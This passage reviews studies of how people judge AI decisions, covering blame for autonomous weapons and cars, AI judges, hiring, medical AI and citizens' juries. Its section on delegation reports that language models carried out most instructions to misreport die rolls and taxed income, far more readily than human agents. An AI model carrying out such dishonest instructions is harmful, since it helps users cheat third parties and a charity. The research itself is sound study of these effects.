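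Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain this pattern. The pattern did not appear in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Awad and colleagues compare their main result to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the driver nor the car braked for a truck, but press coverage focused on the driver and spread an unfounded rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. They worry that juries will put too little blame on manufacturers, and suggest that safety rules for shared-control cars may have to come from federal law rather than from lawsuits.

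If people judge weapons in the same way, an officer who fails to stop an autonomous weapon could take much of the blame for its error. M. C. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an accident outside their control a "moral crumple zone". The officer's position could be worse than the driver's, because both drivers in the vignettes could have acted, while an officer may have only seconds to notice a problem. Keeping a person on the loop might reassure the public that someone is accountable while directing their anger at someone with little control. Zwald and colleagues found lower blame for operators, which suggests that people make some allowance for lost control, but they may not make enough when the operator had a button to stop the attack.

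### Some people blame machines and others refuse to

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants on harmful decisions by AI systems. They asked how much participants blamed the system, its developers and its users, and let participants decide what blame meant.

People blamed developers more when they saw a decision as unfair, and users more when they saw it as harmful. Seeing a decision as unfair or harmful made little or no difference to how much they blamed the system. For example, when a system's explanation revealed that it had discriminated by gender or race, blame rose for the developers and users but not for the system.

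Lima and colleagues found that participants who thought blaming the machine made sense blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved, while the others chose not to blame it. This finding came from participants' written reasons, after an attempt to change how autonomous the system seemed had failed. It is therefore an association, and some people may have blamed the machine first and justified it afterwards.

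An average can hide this split. EMEX2's near-midpoint rating in Japan could come from people who all thought the machine somewhat responsible, or from two groups that disagreed completely. The difference matters for Danaher's worry about manufacturers steering blame toward their robots, because that would work only on people who think a robot can be blamed.

Lima and colleagues also tested a common proposal for closing responsibility gaps, which is to build systems that explain their decisions. Simple explanations did not change how much people blamed anyone. Such explanations might still help an investigator find out who made a mistake, but the study did not test this.

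### Punishing people who delegate to a machine

Participants had nothing at stake when they answered questions about an invented bombing. In the laboratory experiment by Feier and colleagues, 149 people at a German university could take money from one another. Each had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For some the agent was another participant, and for others an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random. A third person received a bonus if it was correct and nothing extra if it was wrong.

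The third person could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They had to say in advance what they would do in each case, so each third person judged success and failure both with and without delegation. The table shows the average change in pay, in euros.

| Agent available and outcome | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, success | +2.03 | +2.09 | +0.07 |
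| Human, failure | +0.73 | +0.83 | +0.10 |
| Machine, success | +2.38 | +2.70 | +0.32 |
| Machine, failure | +0.85 | +1.30 | +0.44 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine received on average 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own answers, a statistically significant difference. People who had delegated to another person received only 10 cents more, which could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment. All the averages are positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

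The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Finding that one difference is significant and another is not does not show that the two differ from each other, and the article reports no direct test. In a rough test based on its figures, the advantage of a machine over a human agent after a failure was about 35 cents, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if people treated both kinds of delegation alike. Delegating to a machine also brought 32 cents more after a success, though that difference was not significant. The participants may have liked the choice to use the algorithm whatever the outcome.

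In the abstract of a 2021 preprint, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl wrote that decision-makers could "rid themselves of guilt" by delegating to machines. In the published abstract, they wrote about avoiding punishment instead, which is closer to what they measured, since they didn't ask the delegators how guilty they felt. Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp studied guilt in a game where players divided money and shared the decision with either a person or a machine. Players felt about equally guilty in both cases.

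Among the participants in Germany, 56% of those who could use the machine delegated, compared with 46% of those who could use another person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who expected to have made more errors were more likely to delegate, which suggests that most were trying to earn the third person the bonus. Companies or officials might start delegating to avoid blame if they learned that blaming an algorithm works. The preprint cites Lufthansa, which blamed its automated booking system when fares jumped after its rival Air Berlin collapsed in 2017. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms.

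### Asking a machine to cheat

People may delegate to avoid their own disapproval as well as other people's. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest player would earn 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

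In the first study, one group of participants reported the rolls themselves. Three other groups had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and they instructed it in different ways.

| How participants made their reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose honest or dishonest examples to train the program | about 50% |
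| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results among those who did. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule that reports every roll of one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the program.

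Part of the difference between the groups comes from how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven positions, and they counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. If participants had set the dial at random, about 14% would have counted as honest, almost exactly the share the researchers found. A person who set it one notch from accuracy may have wanted a compromise between two reasonable-sounding goals. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, so the definition cannot explain all of the cheating.

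The first two studies compare delegating to a machine with doing the job oneself. To compare machines with human agents, the researchers had 390 people write instructions for both in ordinary language. They found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. In a second game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

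Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Forbidding misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. Newer models might respond differently, but a person who wants something dishonest done has a reason to prefer an agent that seldom refuses.

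These results suggest that commanders could use machines to bring about unlawful attacks without explicitly ordering them, a problem for armies that has little to do with blame after the event. A commander who wants a pilot to carry out such an attack has to put the order into words and risk a refusal. With a targeting system, the commander can give more weight to destroying launchers and less to avoiding nearby houses, without ordering an attack on any particular house. The dial in the experiment is only loosely comparable to these settings, because military law and superiors constrain them and the system may record them. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

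### Why people who want accountability may assign less blame

Zwald and colleagues found that people blame an operator less as the machine's autonomy grows. This drop in blame may be what many opponents of autonomous weapons fear when they worry that nobody would be accountable for them. Someone who thinks it unfair to blame an operator for a decision the machine made has good reason to worry that nobody will answer for it.

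People may also mean different things by accountability. Philosophers distinguish a gap in blame from a gap in explanation, which occurs when nobody can say why a system acted as it did or when a public agency does not explain its decision to citizens. A family whose house an autonomous drone has destroyed might want an explanation, compensation or a promise that it won't happen again, even if they don't think any one officer is guilty. The experiments on blame measure none of these things. If people are not looking for an officer to punish, that would help explain why the promise of accountable officers had no effect in the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues.

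People's judgments conflict if they demand accountability in general but accept the machine as an excuse in a particular case. Feier and colleagues provide weak evidence of this. The ratings of General Smith are evidence against it, because people judged the commander more harshly for using a machine. The shared-control crashes suggest another problem, which is that people readily blame the human closest to the accident but assign little blame to the manufacturer.

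Whom people blame does not settle who is responsible. If Sparrow is right, it was unfair to blame General Smith. His critics' view implies that people who blamed EMEX2 were letting humans escape responsibility. The findings still matter to both sides because public anger can influence which officers an army investigates, and juries decide many lawsuits over accidents.

### From a few cents to a real war

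The games and the vignettes have nearly opposite weaknesses. Participants in the games made real choices, but the most anyone could gain by cheating at dice was 25 cents. With lives at stake, an officer may be far less willing to use a vague instruction to get around a rule, but may also have much stronger reasons to do it, such as fear for their own troops or pressure from superiors. The experiments don't show which would matter more. The people who punished others in the German study were mostly young (23 on average) and were judging strangers over a missed bonus. Relatives of the dead, or voters whose own soldiers carried out a strike, would bring loyalties and anger that a puzzle can't produce.

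The vignettes describe serious harm, but participants only imagine it and rate it once. Blame after a real strike develops over months, as governments issue denials, journalists find records and investigators publish reports. An army can also influence who gets blamed by announcing early that "the system" failed. None of these studies followed the same people through such a sequence of events.

Vignettes also include the facts that are hardest to establish in a real case. Participants knew that EMEX2 had decided to bomb the soldiers, and that both drivers of the car had failed to act. After the strike on the school in Minab, investigators first had to find out who had done what. People who read about General Smith could blame him or the pilot, but no experiment described here let participants blame someone for an outdated record.

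## Studies of medical, legal and welfare decisions

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted to rely on AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. A much smaller majority of the same respondents opposed using AI to select military targets, so the wish for human involvement extends beyond war.

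People who want both an AI and a human to read a scan may simply want the most accurate reading, though one of the professors who presented the poll took the answers as a sign that people distrust AI. The question compared AI with a human, not with the two together, and a second reader can catch what the first one misses. Whether the second reader improves accuracy depends on whose reading is used when they disagree. In an invented example, an AI misreads 50 scans in 1,000. If a doctor corrects 20 of those mistakes but wrongly overrules the AI on 30 other scans, the pair misreads 60. The poll can't show how many people would still want the doctor in that case.

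### When people prefer the machine

The term algorithm aversion comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people abandon an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake. People were more forgiving when a human made the same kind of mistake, as MIT's *How we really judge AI* recounts. In 2019, however, Logg and colleagues reported that people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

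*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to the business school MIT Sloan. For each study, coders rated how capable AI seemed at the task and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred the machine only when it seemed more capable than a human and the task needed no personal treatment, as in forecasting sales or dating a painting. Proof that a machine is more accurate meets only the first condition, which may partly explain why so few people would rely on AI alone for a scan. However, the ratings came from coders rather than participants, and tasks that call for personal treatment may also differ in other ways, such as how much is at stake.

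A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of consumer research. The average aversion to AI was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that if one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. The aversion varied with the field and with what researchers called the AI, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that it is often a product of how researchers study it. The small average is compatible with strong aversion to AI in decisions about a biopsy or a prison sentence, because most consumer choices are far less serious.

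### Patients who feel they are not average

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them, a belief the researchers called uniqueness neglect.

This belief can be a worry about performance. Programs generalise from earlier patients, as doctors do, and one that has learned from thousands of typical patients may fail on someone with unusual anatomy or a rare combination of illnesses. A good average won't reassure that person, because a program that reads 95% of all scans correctly could still misread most scans from people with a rare condition. Developers could answer this worry by publishing error rates for different kinds of patient. They might also find that many people who feel exceptional have ordinary scans.

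Other patients may want someone to consider their situation even if the diagnosis would be the same, so better accuracy would not satisfy them. Their objection probably matters less for reading scans than for choosing treatment. A patient's wishes don't affect whether a tumour is present, but the choice between surgery and waiting depends on how the patient weighs pain, risk and time. A poll on AI that chooses treatments would therefore probably find more resistance than Quinnipiac did. In their review, Biały and colleagues similarly conclude that people tend to support AI that extends human abilities, as in diagnosis, and to be more sceptical when it seems to replace judgment.

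### Human and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether Americans think an AI judge is less fair than a human one. Each participant read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. Smith lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, and described both as highly competent.

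They also varied whether Smith had a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. In a hearing before the algorithm, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart from which anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. In the other versions, the reasoning was too complex to describe simply.

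In the first study, 1,710 people rated the fairness of the procedure on a scale from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than a human decision-maker. The gap was 0.35 points for a refund over a smudged lens, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for a sentence involving ten extra years in prison, but the differences between these gaps could be due to chance. If people objected mainly to machines deciding grave matters, the gap should have been clearly wider for the sentence than for the refund.

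A second study, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points. The table gives average fairness ratings calculated from the study's regression results.

| Bail procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

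Participants rated the algorithm 0.23 points higher when it held a hearing and 0.26 points higher when its decision was interpretable. An algorithm with both features scored about as well as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that better procedure can offset the fairness gap.

That conclusion holds only if the human court does not improve as well. Human judges gained at least as much from a hearing and from clear reasoning, so the gap between human and machine courts with the same procedure did not narrow. It was slightly wider with a hearing, though that could be chance. Offsetting might work for small disputes that an arbitrator now decides from documents alone, since a machine could cheaply add a hearing. It would not help in a criminal court that already hears defendants and gives reasons.

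The researchers also estimated which beliefs accounted for the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of it, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood Smith's perspective less well accounted for 12%, and the belief that Smith had less of a voice for only 2%. If these estimates are right, evidence that AI judges are accurate and thorough could close much of the gap. But the researchers measured these beliefs and did not vary them, so people may have called the AI judge inaccurate because they already disliked it. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found a similar gap even when the human and algorithmic assessments were identical.

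### A judge who barely looks

A court could also let a human judge make the final decision after consulting an algorithm's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with 7,651 people and the same three kinds of case in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. The fairness gap disappeared, even when the judge gave the case minimal scrutiny. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment in which people also rated such hybrid decisions much like human ones.

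Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their participants hardly distinguished a careful review from a cursory one, so a court could win public approval without giving defendants real protection.

The human's involvement closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because a human official is less reassuring to people who expect officials to be biased. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that few of the local police were Black.

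*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared four ways of deciding where to send police, whom to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. People rated a human who used a machine's prediction as one source among others the fairest, and a machine alone the least fair. They saw little difference between a human working without a machine and one who usually just followed the machine's prediction. Unlike participants in the court study, they thought serious human involvement made a decision somewhat fairer, but they also found a mostly passive official acceptable.

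Yurrita and others found in a study of loan decisions that adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the process was. People may care whether the human decides or only supervises, which would matter for weapons with a human on the loop.

### From potholes to parole

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), studied perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision-maker has the right to be obeyed or accepted. About 600 Americans on Mechanical Turk each read 30 short descriptions of public decisions and rated their agreement with "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100. Half the participants read about decisions made by humans and half about decisions made by a computer program. The share of wrong decisions varied from 10% to 50%. The descriptions of the program's decisions also said that the organisation had hired a professional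 to oversee the decision, had only notified citizens that a program was deciding, or had done neither.

| What the program decides | Average legitimacy | Gain from oversight compared with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | +1.9 | 2 (could be chance) |
| Which schools get funds | −7.8 | 9 |
| Which neighbourhoods police patrol | −5.5 | 17 |
| Which health services a patient gets | −11.3 | 13 |
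| Which prisoners get parole | −13.5 | 19 |

People accepted the program less for graver decisions, and oversight raised acceptance more for those decisions. In the court experiment, the stakes made no clear difference. One possible reason is that people here rated both potholes and parole, which encouraged them to compare the two, while each participant in the court experiment saw only one case. However, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a Dutch-led study by Araujo and others in which people rated algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe.

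Each increase of ten percentage points in the program's error rate lowered its legitimacy by about 11 points, while professional oversight raised it by about 34 points compared with neither oversight nor notice to citizens. By that measure, people would accept an error rate about 30 percentage points higher if a professional oversaw the program. Part of the gain from oversight may reflect a penalty for secrecy, because the comparison text included an explicit statement that the organisation did not inform citizens or provide oversight.

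Waldman and Martin call the overseer a human in the loop, but the text participants read didn't say that anyone had to approve a decision before it took effect. They also report that people rated the overseen program (+8.9) above human decision-makers (−8.7). This doesn't show that people prefer a supervised machine to a person, because the descriptions of human decisions mentioned no oversight.

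In Waldman and Martin's study, mistakes lowered the legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of the program, by about 15 points for each ten-percentage-point rise in the error rate. Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion would suggest the reverse. The results may differ because Dietvorst's participants saw an algorithm make mistakes, while Waldman and Martin's only read its error rate as a percentage.

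### Appeals and reasons

The newest evidence on appeals comes from a study of hiring, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). In it, 1,919 American job seekers each chose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that they chose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Gain in percentage points |
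|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants, then a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

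Applicants did not value an appeal more when the system wrongly rejected 30 of every 100 qualified people than when it wrongly rejected ten. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand that a change of up to five points would be negligible, and the change for appeals was within three. If applicants wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants partly value an appeal as a sign of respect. But applicants may also have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or assumed that an employer who offers them makes fewer mistakes than stated. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

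When AI screens applications first, no human sees the ones it rejects. Applicants still valued this arrangement only three points less than the one in which a human decides every case. As in the courts, they seem to have given nearly full credit for involving a human, even though that human could not help anyone the AI had wrongly rejected.

Giving reasons can improve people's view of a machine's decision more than their view of a human's, if the reasons concern the individual. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 Germans about three cases: an Afghan asylum seeker who wants to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother seeking a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants read only the decision, some read that it followed the "applicable regulations", and some read the general criteria.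 Others also read how the criteria applied to the person, or what would have had to be different for another result.

The last two kinds of reason raised fairness ratings more than general criteria did. They helped automated decisions more than human ones, and in some cases nearly closed the gap between them. The flowchart in the American bail study did not help the algorithm more than the human. It made the court's method easy to follow but did not show how the method applied to Smith's circumstances. Individual reasons may work better because they ease the suspicion that machines overlook a person's particular circumstances. However, the researchers wrote these reasons themselves. A real system might produce an explanation that sounds just as personal but misstates how it reached the decision.

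### Accepting a decision without thinking it fair

People can think a procedure is fair and still be angry at the result, or put up with a procedure they think is unfair because they have no better option. The legal psychologist Tom Tyler found that people comply more willingly with decisions that go against them if they think the process was fair. But later studies of American courts found that people who disagree with a ruling tend to think the court is less legitimate.

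Studies have used different designs to keep case outcomes from affecting comparisons of human and AI judges. In one study, John Smith lost his case whether the judge was human or AI, so the outcome could not explain a difference in how participants rated the two judges. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not tell participants the outcome. Both designs isolate opinions of the procedure, but neither shows whether people would obey an AI judge.

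Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to rate, on a five-point scale, the legitimacy of AI hiring and their intention to apply to employers that use it. Legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply. A company that counts applications, or a welfare office that counts complaints, could therefore conclude that people approve of AI when they only need the job or the benefits.

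### How far the results carry over to killing

Accuracy matters a lot to people in both fields. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, a modest advantage in accuracy led most people to choose the autonomous drone. Job seekers valued a large cut in wrongful rejections as much as having a human decide. Only 3% of respondents would rely on AI alone for a scan, which seems to conflict with these results, but they could choose AI and a human together, an option Rosendorf and colleagues didn't offer. When Bigman and Gray let people choose a doctor advised by a computer, hardly anyone wanted the computer to decide alone. If respondents could choose a drone that finds targets and waits for an officer's approval, support for the fully autonomous drone might fall just as low.

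People also want a human in charge when nobody's life is at stake. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. Opposition to autonomous weapons may therefore reflect a general dislike of being under a machine's authority as well as beliefs about killing. The civilian studies also raise the concern that people's wish for a human is easily satisfied. If a cursory human review makes an AI-assisted criminal sentence seem as fair as one decided by a human, an officer's approval after a few seconds might do the same for an AI-assisted air strike. An experiment could test this by telling some respondents that the officer spent ten minutes reviewing the target and others that the officer spent ten seconds.

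Explanations have received much less attention in research on weapons. In civilian life, a rejected applicant can use an explanation to correct the file or challenge the reasoning. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) points out that administrative law treats reasons, participation and review, as well as accuracy, as part of what makes state coercion lawful. People may still accept less explanation in return for better results. Wang and colleagues cite research by Nussberger and others in which people wanted to understand AI decisions at every level of accuracy, but cared less about understanding them as accuracy rose. Citizens' juries on health and justice have weighed the same trade-off. An explanation after a strike could help relatives, investigators and voters, but the person killed could not use it to challenge the decision.

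Civilian decisions differ from military targeting most clearly in consent and appeal. Hearings, individual reasons and appeals all made civilian systems more acceptable, but an army cannot offer any of them to a target before it fires, and the target has not consented to the decision. A doctor and a patient also normally want the same result, so a more accurate machine serves both, while a weapon that identifies enemy soldiers more accurately is worse for those soldiers.

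The studies also differ in whether respondents could be subject to the decisions they were asked about. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers about systems that would judge people like them, and cite evidence that people subject to a decision react differently from observers. The Americans in the drone experiment were judging a risk to villagers in Nigeria, and might accept an error rate for strangers that they would refuse for their own family. The nearest equivalent to asking patients about medical AI would be to ask people who live where the drones fly.

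## Interviews, open answers and citizens' panels

In most research on attitudes to AI, people can choose only among answers the researchers wrote. Of the 251 studies Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments, while 8.4% used interviews and 6% other qualitative methods. Studies that let people answer in their own words can reveal reasons the researchers did not anticipate. A few also give people evidence and several days to discuss it before they answer.

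### What Americans wrote about autonomous weapons

In the 2013 poll that found 55% opposed to autonomous weapons, Carpenter also asked the 1,000 respondents to explain their answers in their own words. She tagged each reply with the reasons it contained and counted the tags. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* describes a first pass through about half of the replies. The most frequent reason for opposition was that machines cannot match human judgment of a situation. Many opponents also mentioned accountability, empathy or the risk of error. In a later account on Good Authority, three of the four most common tags among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Supporters wrote mainly about protecting American troops, and few of them mentioned foreign civilians.

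Almost no respondent said that machines without human emotions would commit fewer war crimes, as some advocates of autonomous weapons argue. Very few opponents feared a robot uprising, although critics blame hype for public opposition. Some opponents worried instead about hackers, or about a future tyrannical government using the weapons against Americans.

Carpenter saw no evidence that Americans believe the argument about war crimes. But an open answer records what comes to mind in a minute or so, and people may leave out an argument they would accept. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, most people chose the machine after reading that it would mistake fewer civilians for insurgents.

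Carpenter concludes that most opponents gave moral reasons, but this depends on what counts as moral. One respondent who had served in the military wrote that a human could see that supposed enemy fighters were really children, and that a machine would not. That is a prediction about performance, and a better machine could prove it wrong. Another wrote that killing should be "subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack", an objection that would remain however good the sensors became. Since doubts about machines' judgment were the most frequent reason in the first pass, some of the opposition that Carpenter calls moral may depend on how well the machines work. In that case, her respondents' reasons were closer than they seem to those in the drone experiment, where people wrote mostly about mistakes.

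The replies also give reasons and conditions that can't be seen in the poll's percentages. Many people who opposed the campaign for a treaty did not object to a ban, but thought that only the military should make such decisions. "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person," one wrote. Some who "somewhat" favoured the weapons did so on condition that the weapons could pick targets without killing "innocent women and children".

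Carpenter presented the results at a UN meeting in Geneva as a consultant to Article 36, a disarmament group associated with the campaign for a ban. She said she was not taking sides. But coding involves many judgment calls, so the ranking of reasons would be more convincing if someone with no link to the campaign had reached it independently.

### Four British focus groups on defence

A reader of Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva objected that the public conscience is the common sense of a group, which individual opinions reflect only imperfectly. Focus groups at least let people respond to one another. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024) reports on four focus groups that met online in May 2022 for about an hour each. The researchers recruited participants through a university's volunteer databases and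 social media, and grouped them by age. The abstract reports 20 participants, but the participant table adds up to 21 and includes nobody between 41 and 50.

Participants accepted AI that processes data, takes over routine work, disposes of bombs, scouts dangerous areas or warns of incoming missiles. They objected to AI making critical decisions without a person, especially decisions to use lethal force. They also said that programmers pass their biases on to the machine. It is consistent to want humans in charge and also see them as a source of bias, since a second person may catch a mistake that the programmer built in. Hadlington and colleagues, however, find this combination of views somewhat paradoxical.

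Some participants found it hard to trust a computer at all, while others were thinking of the people behind it. One trusted the military "to some degree", and another said that a technology is only as good as those who create it. A more accurate weapon might reassure the first group but would do little for people who distrust the organisation using it. This distinction rests on only a few published remarks, but a poll question about "the military using AI" would not capture it.

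All four groups raised the question of who would answer for a machine's decisions. One participant imagined an AI that decides to bomb a compound that turns out to be a school, and asked whether the programmer would be responsible, the person overseeing the drone, or "the people who were in the room". Less than four years later, the strike on the school in Minab raised much the same question.

Several participants said films had shaped their ideas, and one participant could not always tell whether something was real or from a film. But stories of machines turning on humanity did not come up often, which fits the replies to Carpenter.

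The researchers' interpretation is more debatable than the quotations. They write that participants who described AI as working within limits set by humans missed its purpose, because a Pentagon advisory board defines military AI partly by its ability to work without much human oversight. But some of those remarks express a wish for humans to set the limits, which isn't a factual mistake. One of the researchers works for the British defence ministry's science laboratory, which also controls access to the data, and the article recommends better information to allay the public's fears. Another reader of the same transcripts might have recommended requiring a person to approve every strike.

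### Two citizens' juries in England

A citizens' jury is a small group chosen to resemble the population. Its members have more time, and they hear and question expert witnesses before giving a verdict on a policy question. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days, and each juror received £500. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched them to the results of a national survey on whether people were comfortable with fully automated decisions, and 23 of the 36 jurors were not.

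The jurors chose among three automated systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and could give a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The jurors voted in four scenarios: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding a criminal justice case that depended on whether an offender was likely to reoffend.

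| Scenario | A: least accurate, full explanation | B: in between | C: most accurate, no explanation | Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In health care nearly everyone chose accuracy. In recruitment most jurors chose the compromise, and in criminal justice the most explainable system got the most votes but not a majority.

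The jurors' reasons concerned how an explanation would be used. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and jurors had heard that patients seldom ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. A rejected job applicant, however, can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also put less weight on accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there is one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they thought that reasons could show offenders what to work on and make it easier to challenge decisions based on biased data. One juror doubted that AI could discern anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Others replied that police officers are biased too, and that a machine might correct for their bias.

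The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between health care and the other fields. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a wrongly accused defendant might have led more jurors to favor explanation, and hearing from a victim of someone released by mistake might have led more to favor accuracy. Three independent overseers had checked the materials for bias, so a careful review can still leave this kind of imbalance in place.

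The juries also differed from each other in the recruitment scenario, where the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. If all 36 had voted independently, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 57. But each jury had talked for days before voting, and a persuasive member or an early consensus can sway the whole group. For some purposes, the study is therefore more like a sample of two groups than a sample of 36 people. Votes in the other scenarios were similar in both cities, so the preference for accuracy in health care is the most secure result.

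It also agrees with larger surveys. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger and others had participants set the balance between accuracy and explanation with a slider, and participants put accuracy first. Questions that leave out the trade-off give a different impression. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but it didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

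### Whether discussion changes minds

The article on the English juries reports only the final votes. Most jurors were uncomfortable with full automation beforehand and then chose a fully automated system for strokes, but all three systems on offer were automated, so their choice doesn't show that five days of evidence changed their minds. To measure a change, researchers would need to ask the same question before and after the jury, and put it to a comparison group that took no part.

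In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefings, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing. It had 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. There was also a smaller pair of groups in Colorado, whose AI law was the subject of the poll.

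A month later the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During deliberation they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Such approval keeps a human in the loop, so this finding is not evidence that discussion makes people willing to let a machine decide alone.

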